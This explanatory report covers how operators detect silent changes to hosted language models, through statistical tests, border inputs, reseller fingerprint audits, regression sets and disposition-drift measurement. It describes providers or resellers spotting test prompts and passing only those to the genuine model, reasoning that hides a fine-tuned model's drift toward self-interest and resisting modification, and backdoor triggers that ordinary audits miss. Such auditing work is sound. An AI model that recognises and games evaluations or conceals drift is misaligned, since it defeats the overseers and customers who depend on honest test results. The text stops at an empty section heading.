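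Users complained in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its own evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug began, Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) announced that the company had found the causes. The model names didn't change during that time.

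### Why the shop needs a statistical test

An unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, so comparing an answer saved in March with one from June won't show the shop whether the model has changed.

Much of the variation is deliberate. A model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It gives each possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

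$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the software almost always picks the token with the highest score.

The probabilities a hosted model returns for the same prompt also vary. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain that a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests can slightly alter the arithmetic for each one. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the same one-letter prompt for two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

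The shop therefore has to compare many earlier answers with many later ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, state this as a two-sample test. Let *P* be the distribution of answers that produced the reference sample, and *Q* the distribution that the endpoint produces now. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P=Q \qquad\qquad H_1: P\neq Q$$

A test's false alarm rate is the probability that one check reports a change when *P* and *Q* are equal. Its power is the probability that one check reports a change when they differ. For an open-weight model, the reference sample can also come from running the published weights on a computer the tester controls. The test then shows whether a host is serving the model faithfully.

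Gao and colleagues compare whole passages of text. They ask for continuations of 25 Wikipedia excerpts, collect about ten answers to each, and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two old answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also agree at 12, and an old and a new answer agree at only 9. The distance between the samples, before rescaling, is:

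$$12+12-2\times 9=6$$

If the model hasn't changed, old and new answers should agree with each other as often as answers within one sample do, so the distance between the two samples should be near zero.

At a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or compressed to lower numerical precision. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It could usually detect fine-tuning (further training on new examples) after as few as 42 steps.

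The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted an endpoint if its answers matched those from Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven failed. The answers from Perplexity's version of one small model differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang cofounded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. These services have had more than two years to change, so the results are weak evidence about the same companies today.

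One audit costs only a dollar, but the cost adds up if the shop checks several times a day. The test is also less reliable at detecting small changes. Two newer methods address both problems by using only the first token of each answer.

### Log probability tracking

Some providers will return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the answer. A drawn token shows only which option won, whereas the log probabilities show how close the others were. Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows:

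1. Send the prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens. Do this *N* times for the reference sample and *N* times later.
2. If a token is missing from one response's list, fill in the lowest value on that list. The true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each sample, then take the mean absolute difference across all *m* tokens:

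$$S=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{old}}-\bar a_i^{\text{new}}\right|$$

4. Pool the responses, split them at random into two groups of *N*, and recalculate *S*. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an *S* at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the responses contain only two tokens. Their average log probabilities were −0.70 and −1.20 in March, and −0.85 and −1.10 in June. The differences are 0.15 and 0.10, so *S* is 0.125. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an *S* of at least 0.125, the p-value is 0.004, and ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation. Step 4 is called a permutation test. It does not require knowing in advance how much an endpoint normally fluctuates, because the pooled responses already contain that information.

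The choice of prompt hardly matters for detecting a change. Fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout a model, which shifts its output probabilities even for a meaningless input. In a test of 16 prompts, the longest did only about 1% better than "x".

The TinyChange benchmark measures how sensitive detection methods are to changes in a model. It contains 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models, 290 in all, made by fine-tuning the model, adding random noise to its weights or deleting some weights, in amounts from tiny to large. Each method is scored by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher test score than an unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

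| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so there is only weak evidence that log probability tracking beats the algebra questions overall. Log probability tracking has a clearer advantage on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions required the deletion of about 6% and Model Equality Testing required half. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, was hard for all three methods to detect. One training step with LoRA changed one model's weights about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

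The yearly costs use GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They assume that the operator sends each prompt once an hour. For log probability tracking, that means one request of about 1.4 input tokens and one output token:

$$8{,}760\times\frac{1.4\times 3+1\times 12}{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.14\text{ dollars}$$

At that rate, collecting the ten new responses used in the benchmark takes ten hours. An operator who wants a complete new sample every hour would still pay only about $1.40 a year.

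Availability is a bigger obstacle than cost. On OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers, 23% of the endpoints that responded (164 of 710) returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, which blocks the cheapest form of the test there. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, doesn't return log probabilities.

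### How often endpoints change

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They compared each day's 24 responses with the previous day's and flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Adding up the time they watched each endpoint gives 42.8 years, so the rate was:

$$\frac{37}{42.8}\approx 0.86\text{ changes per endpoint per year}$$

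The 37 suspected changes average about one per endpoint every 14 months, but rates differed widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 per endpoint per year, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 endpoint-years. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37. A hosted model with public weights is not necessarily more stable, because any host can choose its own precision, serving software and hardware.

Nobody confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. The researchers asked four providers about earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

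To avoid false alarms, the researchers used a much stricter rule than in the benchmark. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7. A jump that large is unlikely to be chance, but the rule would have missed many smaller changes, so the true rate for these endpoints was probably higher than 0.86.

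### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a test that needs only the text of the model's answer. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output.

At a low temperature, a border input is extremely sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so the model picks each half the time. An update then raises the first token's score by 0.01:

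| Temperature | First token before the update | First token after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |

The shop would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice the difference at temperature 1, but only a few at 0.001, where the second token almost never appears.

The paper proves a general version of this. With only two tokens in contention, its measure of how easy a small change is to detect, the squared signal-to-noise ratio, reduces to:

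$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,d^2}{T^2}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the first token, and *d* is how fast the gap between the two tokens' scores changes as the weights change. When the tokens are tied, *p* stays at one half and the ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls. When they are not tied, *p* approaches 0 or 1 so quickly that the ratio falls to zero. An ordinary prompt at temperature zero is therefore a poor detector, because the model keeps giving the same answer after a small change.

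Exact ties can occur because computers round scores to limited precision, though in theory they should almost never happen. The small fluctuations described earlier can also tip a near-tie either way. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero. It keeps the prompts whose answers differ, then samples each 50 times as a reference.

The simplest form of the later check compares which tokens appear. If the reference sample contains "yes" and "no" and the new sample contains only "yes", the check reports a mismatch. An unchanged model can also cause one, because a short run of answers may happen to miss a token. For *k* equally likely tokens, with *n*₁ reference answers and *n*₂ new ones, the paper gives this limit on the false alarm rate:

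$$P(\text{false alarm})\le k\left[\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_1}+\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n_2}\right]$$

With two tied tokens and 50 reference answers, the first term in the brackets is practically zero. Three new answers then give a false alarm rate of 25% for each prompt, while ten give about 0.2%:

$$2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{3}=0.25 \qquad\qquad 2\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}\approx 0.002$$

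The 25% is the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way. Using five prompts and raising the alarm at any mismatch would make things worse, because an unchanged model would then set it off 76% of the time:

$$1-0.75^5\approx 0.76$$

Ten answers to each prompt would solve this but would more than triple the cost. In the experiments, B3IT instead measures how far the proportions have moved for each prompt, averages over the prompts, and raises the alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in proportions. If the reference is 50–50, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. An unchanged model produces a mixture of the two and averages 0.25 over many checks, while a model that now always picks one of the tied tokens gives 0.5 on every prompt.

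Suppose the shop uses five prompts and sets the threshold at 0.45. An unchanged model can exceed it only if all five prompts happen to give three identical answers:

$$0.25^5\approx 0.001$$

Fifteen requests now give a false alarm rate of about 0.1%. Real prompts aren't perfectly balanced and the reference proportions are estimates, so the shop should find its own threshold by running the check repeatedly before relying on it. Even at a 0.1% rate, hourly checks would produce several false alarms a year.

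On a nine-model version of TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90. Its full check of 15 requests, run every hour, cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest other text-only method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

### Border inputs on commercial endpoints

The researchers looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 78% of the endpoints and the full five on 69%. Two endpoints failed because the provider hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the model's first token. They excluded endpoints with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the results may not apply to the most expensive models. GPT-6 Astra, for example, doesn't let customers set the temperature.

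For the monitoring study, the researchers checked 53 endpoints from an earlier set daily for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. They found eight changes. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of them. On 29 January, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so customers who kept using the old name got a different model with about twice as many weights.

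Eight changes in 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study:

$$\frac{8}{53\times 23/365}\approx 2.4$$

With only eight events, the true rate could easily be half or twice that. The two studies also used different endpoints and rules for counting a change. The shop can reasonably expect between zero and a few changes per year on any one endpoint, depending mostly on the provider.

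After a real change, the old border inputs may no longer be tied, and the shop has to search for new ones. This search cost less than half a cent per endpoint in the study. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes an alternative that uses the same ordinary-language prompts for every endpoint and accumulates evidence across checks.

### Checking a reseller

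The shop might buy access to the hosted model from a reseller, also called a relay, which forwards requests to other companies' endpoints. The shop then has to check that the reseller is supplying the model it advertises, because the reseller could save money by sending requests to a cheaper one.

To answer this, the shop needs a reference from an endpoint it trusts, usually the developer's own. Comparing the reseller's endpoint with its own past isn't enough, because the reseller may have been substituting a model from the first day. *KBF* (2026) adds that resellers change suppliers and settings so often that collecting a stable history is difficult.

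*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Model Equality Testing to make this comparison for three unofficial resellers. On mathematics and science questions, the answers one reseller sold as coming from GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 differed detectably from the official models' answers. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the samples the tester collected.

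*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang et al., October 2026) presents a cheaper method called distributional fingerprint auditing. It works because models are bad at choosing at random. When asked to pick a number from a list, each model picks some numbers more often than others, and the numbers it favors differ from those of other models.

The audit uses five such questions, two in Chinese and three in English. The tester first asks the trusted endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the results. An audit then asks the reseller each question 50 times, for 250 requests in total. For each question, a chi-squared test compares how often the two endpoints gave each answer and produces a p-value. Answers in the wrong format count as a category of their own. The method combines the five p-values like this:

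$$C=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\frac{1}{2}-p_j\right)\right] \qquad\qquad p=\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan C$$

This formula lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. If one question gives a p-value of 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, then *C* is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. The plain average of the five p-values would be 0.4, so a tester who relied on it would miss the difference.

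Miao and colleagues tested all 240 cases in which one of 16 models replaced another. Most gave average p-values between 0.0001 and 0.001. For the four advertised models they examined more closely, the audit reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of these four cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and building a reference cost between $0.06 and $0.96.

A reseller may also replace only some requests, which Miao and colleagues call mixed routing. Suppose the advertised model picks "7" in 60% of its answers, and a cheaper model does so in 20%. If the reseller's answers contain "7" half the time, the best estimate is that the cheaper model handled a quarter of the requests:

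$$0.75\times 0.60+0.25\times 0.20=0.50$$

The method makes this estimate from all five questions at once, and tries each model on a list of possible substitutes. With an even mixture, the typical error was about 6 percentage points for 250 requests and 3 for 1,000. These results come from simulations that drew on stored answers. In them, the substitute was always on the list and the mixture was the same for every question. Either condition could fail with a real reseller.

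The audit can also reject a reseller that is supplying the right model. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed its settings, for example by adding a neutral system prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after minor changes like these, but some of them made the other three models fail often. DeepSeek Flash passed at most 1% of the time when told to answer directly or in lowercase. The shop should give the reseller and the trusted endpoint identical settings, and investigate any failure before accusing anyone of fraud.

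The trusted endpoint can change too. If the developer updates its model after the shop stores the reference, an honest reseller will start to fail the test. The shop could check whether the reference is out of date by asking the trusted endpoint the same 250 questions on the day of a failure.

### Choosing a method

The AUCs for the two first-token methods come from different versions of TinyChange, so the small gap between them means little.

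| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers of about 50 tokens | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year for hourly sampling | 77.4% median power against compression and watermarks; AUC 0.670 on small changes | Light fine-tuning, 16-bit versus 32-bit arithmetic |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities, which 23% of endpoints return | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | AUC 0.915 on small changes | LoRA, anything that leaves the first token alone |
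| B3IT | First token at temperature zero, and at least one border input | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | AUC 0.90 on small changes | Hidden reasoning, anything that leaves the first token alone |
| Distributional fingerprint auditing | Short text answers and a trusted endpoint | $0.003–$0.048 per audit, plus the reference | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models | Small updates to the same model, which the study didn't test; alarms from harmless settings |

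If the shop buys directly from the provider, log probability tracking is the first choice where the endpoint supports it, followed by B3IT. If the model offers neither log probabilities nor a temperature setting, only the methods that compare ordinary text remain. The shop could adapt the five questions from the reseller audit by storing the endpoint's own answers as the reference, although Miao and colleagues didn't test them for this purpose.

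None of these methods would have found OpenAI's image bug, because none sends images. A one-letter prompt also can't reveal a fault that affects only long inputs, or a safety filter that reacts only to certain topics. TinyChange doesn't include edits to the system prompt, the cause of the Grok incidents, so its scores don't measure how reliably the first-token methods would detect them. An added instruction should usually shift the first token's probabilities, because it becomes part of the input to every request, and the reseller experiments showed that even a neutral prompt can change a model's choices.

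Faults that affect only a few requests are also hard to catch. In early August 2025, Anthropic's routing bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of reaching a wrong server, a daily check of 15 requests would have included even one affected answer only 11% of the time:

$$1-0.992^{15}\approx 0.11$$

A single odd answer wouldn't have moved the average past the threshold anyway. Even in the worst hour, at 16%, only two or three of the 15 would have been affected. Customers' complaints and the shop's own records of failed conversations are better ways to find faults like this.

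### Providers that recognize the test

A provider can easily tell that hourly requests containing just the letter "x" are a test. If it wanted to hide a change, it could send those requests to the old model, or store the old log probabilities and return them. A dishonest reseller could recognize the five questions and pass only those to the genuine model. The estimate of mixed routing would then describe the test requests, not the shop's real traffic.

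Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider caught doing this would suffer more than one that updated a model without notice. That is probably true of a large developer, but it is less reassuring when the provider is an anonymous reseller, which can close and reopen under another name.

The shop can make its tests harder to spot by sending them through the same account as its customers' requests, at irregular times and with varied prompts. Model Equality Testing suits this because it works with any prompts, including typical customer questions with personal details removed. A provider couldn't easily treat those prompts differently without also giving many real customers the genuine model. The test's longer answers cost more, so the shop might run it once a month and use a first-token method in between.

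Caching can hide a change without any intent to deceive. In 2024 Fireworks disclosed that it reused stored answers for similar requests. The shop's own gateway may also store answers, and then a repeated test prompt might never reach the provider. The shop should turn caching off for test requests wherever it can.

### New model or new hardware

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers has changed, but not why. New weights, lower precision, an added instruction and a different type of GPU can all shift the same probabilities. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that much of the research is about identifying which of several models an endpoint is serving, although behavior can also vary while the provider considers the model the same. A provider could therefore truthfully answer the shop's complaint by saying it hasn't changed the model.

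The shop can sometimes narrow down the cause. It can first compare the date of the alarm with the provider's changelog and status page, as the B3IT researchers did with Together AI's redirect. If another host sells the same snapshot, the shop can test that endpoint too. A change on only one host points to that host's hardware, software or settings, while a change on both at about the same time points to the model's developer. For an open-weight model, the shop can run the published files itself and check whether the endpoint matched them before the alarm but not after.

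The shop shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because hardware or serving software caused it. All three of Anthropic's bugs were of that kind, and they made answers worse for weeks. Whatever the cause, the shop should save the new answers alongside the old ones, note the time of the first abnormal check, and test whether the assistant now performs worse at its job.

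## Testing whether a changed model behaves worse

A change detector would raise the same alarm if the provider had fixed a bug or removed a safety filter, so the alarm doesn't show whether the hosted model's answers have become better or worse. To find out, the shop has to grade answers from both versions on the same tasks.

### Comparing versions item by item

A regression set is a fixed set of test inputs that an operator runs on both the old and the new version to find what got worse. The shop could build one from its March evaluation, past customer conversations with personal details removed, and every failure it has fixed since. Each input needs a grading rule, such as that the assistant must refund the right amount or must refuse to reveal another customer's address. The shop should store the old version's answers at approval, because the provider may no longer offer that version by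 the time an alarm goes off.

The simplest comparison is the share of inputs whose outcome changed. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as:

$$D=\Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x)\neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

Here *g*(*x*) is the outcome for input *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the customer to a person or authorizing an action. When the value is above zero, the operator can see which inputs to inspect. Some of those outcomes may have changed for the better, so the value alone doesn't show a failure. The measure misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both count as "answering". Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend also grading correctness, and adding a fresh set of inputs to the fixed set at each update.

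Suppose the shop grades 500 saved questions as correct or wrong:

| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version correct | 410 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 10 |

Both versions answer 450 of the 500 questions correctly, so accuracy stays at 90%. But 40 questions went from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right, so 16% of the outcomes changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls a question that only the old version gets right a negative flip. The negative flip rate here is 40 out of the 450 questions the old version got right, or 8.9%. If the 40 new mistakes are about refunds and the 40 new successes are about opening hours, the shop is worse off even though accuracy is the same.

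Some of those flips may be chance. If an unchanged model gets a question right 80% of the time, two runs will disagree about it 32% of the time:

$$2\times 0.8\times 0.2=0.32$$

The shop can run the old version twice to estimate how many answers flip without any update. It needs to run each question many times to find out which answers changed because of the update.

### Gains and losses that cancel

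In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models by running each of 900 public test items 50 times per model, changing only the model name. They counted an item as better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of items. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and repeated the analysis, at least 95% of the shuffles produced no changed items.

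| Update | Test items | Change in average (points) | Items that got better | Items that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
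| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every row contains both gains and losses, as did all three tests of moving directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator who upgraded because the average rose would have accepted a model that was reliably worse on 4% to 8% of items. The shop would probably see smaller shares on easy customer questions, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

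With one run per version, an operator would have seen a flip from right to wrong for only 87 (43%) of the 202 reliable losses across all nine comparisons. Single runs produced 175 such flips in total, so about half were not reliable losses, and eight were on items that had reliably improved. The paper's stronger claim, that single runs detect none of the 457 reliable gains and losses, follows from its significance test, which one run per version can never pass.

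*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) reports a similar pattern for small open-weight models, though the evidence is weaker. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 1.6 points, but results improved on 11.0% of the questions and worsened on 10.3%. Cacioli ran each question ten times, and for this pair a difference of two correct answers was enough to count as a change. A question that both versions get right half the time would show a difference that large by chance in about 50% of comparisons, so some of the reported changes are probably noise.

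The measured difference between two models can depend as much on the grading rule as on the models. Xu and Wu scored the instruction-following answers twice, once strictly and once loosely, after removing superficial formatting differences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring and 0.04 points lower under loose scoring. The strict score is the relevant one when a program reads the assistant's answers, as when the model calls the refund tool, because a formatting error is then a real failure. The loose score is more relevant for text that a customer reads.

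### How many prompts a test needs

Harmful answers are rare, so a small regression set will often contain none from either version. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain type of prompt, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 3%. It wants 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. If each version answers its own independent prompts, the number needed per version is approximately:

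$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}=\frac{7.85\times(0.0099+0.0291)}{0.02^2}\approx 765$$

The 1.96 comes from the false alarm rate and the 0.842 from the power. If each version answers 765 prompts, the shop should expect about 8 harmful answers from the old version and 23 from the new one. Detecting a smaller change takes many more prompts, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

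Giving both versions the same prompts usually lowers the number. Some prompts are more dangerous than others, and a paired test removes that variation by counting only the prompts on which the versions differ. Let *b* be the share of prompts that only the old version answers harmfully, and *c* the share that only the new one does:

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{7.85\left[b+c-(c-b)^2\right]}{(c-b)^2}$$

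The saving depends on how often the new version fails where the old one already failed:

| Old version's harmful prompts that stay harmful | *b* | *c* | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only as many as chance would produce (3%) | 0.97% | 2.97% | 765 |
| Half | 0.5% | 2.5% | 581 |
| All | 0% | 2% | 385 |

Pairing can therefore halve the number in this example. The shop won't know the overlap in advance, so it should plan for a number near the top of the table.

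With so few harmful answers, it is safer to calculate the p-value exactly. If the update makes no difference, a prompt on which the versions disagree is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Say the new version gives 9 newly harmful answers and the old version had 2 that are now harmless. The chance of a split at least that uneven is 6.5%:

$$2\times\frac{1+11+55}{2^{11}}\approx 0.065$$

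The split of 9 against 2 just misses the 5% significance level, although it looks bad. The shop could reasonably keep the old version while it tests more prompts.

These calculations assume independent prompts. A model that mishandles one wording of a question will often mishandle the others, so six rewordings don't count as six independent tests. In Kaplan's data, this correlation multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, at which point 765 replies provide only as much information as about 255 independent ones. To estimate an overall rate, the shop should spend its budget on different prompts. Repeating a prompt is useful when the shop needs to know about one critical item. Detecting a fall from 90% to 60% correct on a single item takes about 29 runs per version, by the first formula.

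### Stopping as soon as the evidence is clear

If the new version is much worse, the shop would like to find out after 100 prompts instead of 765. But running an ordinary test after every batch and stopping at the first significant result increases the false alarm rate, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) explain in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. Each test is another chance for an unchanged model to seem different, and ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level produce a false alarm about 19% of the time.

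A method called testing by betting avoids the problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the evidence in such a test as the winnings of someone who bets against "no change" in a game that is fair if nothing has changed. In a simple version for the shop, the bettor starts with 1 unit of money. Whenever the old and new versions disagree about a prompt, the bettor stakes half the money on the new version being the harmful one. The money grows by half if that is right and shrinks by half if it is wrong. If both outcomes are equally likely, the bettor breaks even on average:

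$$0.5\times 1.5+0.5\times 0.5=1$$

The shop declares the new version worse when the money reaches 20 units, which is 1 divided by the 5% false alarm rate. Eight harmful answers in a row from the new version would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. If one disagreement went the other way, it would take ten harmful answers from the new version.

The shop can check the total after every prompt because a fair game doesn't raise a bettor's average total. If bettors each started with 1 unit and more than one in 20 reached 20 units and stopped there, the average would exceed 1 unit, which is impossible in a fair game. So at most one bettor in 20 can ever reach 20 units, however long they play, and the false alarm rate stays at or below 5% whenever the shop decides to stop.

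Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, introduced this approach for checking language models. Their test needs a program that scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. For each prompt, it updates the bettor's wealth *W* from the old model's score *s* and the new model's score *s′*:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(s)-\phi(s')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

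The function *φ* is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores the old model produces more often than the new one. It trains on the current scores only after the bet is placed, which keeps the game fair. The tolerance *ε* makes every bet slightly unfavorable, so the tester can ignore differences too small to matter.

The researchers fine-tuned three open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, with up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time. Larger changes took fewer samples to detect. When the model hadn't changed, the test raised an alarm less than 5% of the time. The researchers set one tolerance by measuring how much toxicity scores moved when they changed only the model's sampling settings. An operator can choose the tolerance, *ε*, the same way, since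 the operator already accepts that much variation.

This test also doesn't show whether a changed model is better or worse. In one experiment comparing Llama 3 with a model that translates much better, it raised an alarm in nearly every run after only 100 samples. The shop would have to compare the average scores afterwards to find out which model is better. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary prompts will almost never contain the trigger.

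Zhou and colleagues' newer method, SOLD, decides whether accuracy has improved, worsened or stayed within a tolerance, with a limit on the chance of a wrong decision. An AI judge first predicts the result for every prompt, and people then label a few prompts, one at a time, to correct the judge's errors. Concentrating human labels on the prompts the judge is unsure about can slow the test down. If the judge is nearly certain that the new version is better on some prompt, people will rarely check it, and the method has to give great weight to the few checks they do make. One surprise could then wipe out the bettor's money, so every bet has to stay small and evidence builds up slowly. SOLD therefore makes the chance of labelling each prompt at least proportional to how far the true result could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer human labels than the other methods in simulations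 and on two sets of real model comparisons.

### Detecting drift in a model's disposition

A model's accuracy can stay the same while its general tendencies change, such as how readily it refuses dangerous requests or accepts correction. Kaplan calls these tendencies its disposition. His October 2026 study treats a disposition test like a laboratory scale, which must be checked against known weights before it can be trusted.

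The test has three sets of questions. The first tests for self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, the second tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and the third contains harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, and each question is asked in six wordings. A separate model labels every answer as aligned or not. Kaplan groups the six wordings of each question when calculating uncertainty, so that they don't count as independent evidence.

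As a check that the test finds no change when nothing has changed, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level for 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Only the Qwen model can reason in writing before it answers. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct medical advice.

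| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen seemed unaffected with reasoning on until 90% of its training answers were harmful, but the same weights had clearly drifted at 50% when reasoning was off. The model's internal activity also shifted steadily as the harmful share rose, so the training had changed the model and the reasoning kept the change out of its answers. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning hid about four-fifths of the drift. An operator who tests a model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money is therefore running an untested configuration.

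A single overall score would not have revealed the drift even at 100%. In a preliminary run with reasoning on, Kaplan tested seven dimensions of behavior, and the overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. On self-interest alone, the share fell by about 18 points, but a fall that size in one of seven equally weighted dimensions lowers the average by less than 3 points. Kaplan then wrote new questions for self-interest, because a dimension chosen for its large effect will often show a smaller one when tested again. On the new questions, the share fell by 12 points, still well beyond chance.

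The shop should therefore report refunds, privacy, harmful requests and other categories separately. Each category then needs a stricter threshold, because testing seven categories at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 30% of the time if the tests were independent. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of categories.

Kaplan also reports the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points in the other cases. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was 11 to 23 points, so a test that found no drift could still have missed a large change. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better grader would help little, because the grader caused only 2% to 16% of the variation.

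The study used two small models that Kaplan altered on purpose, and it didn't test provider updates. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift as well in much larger models.

### Safety across model versions

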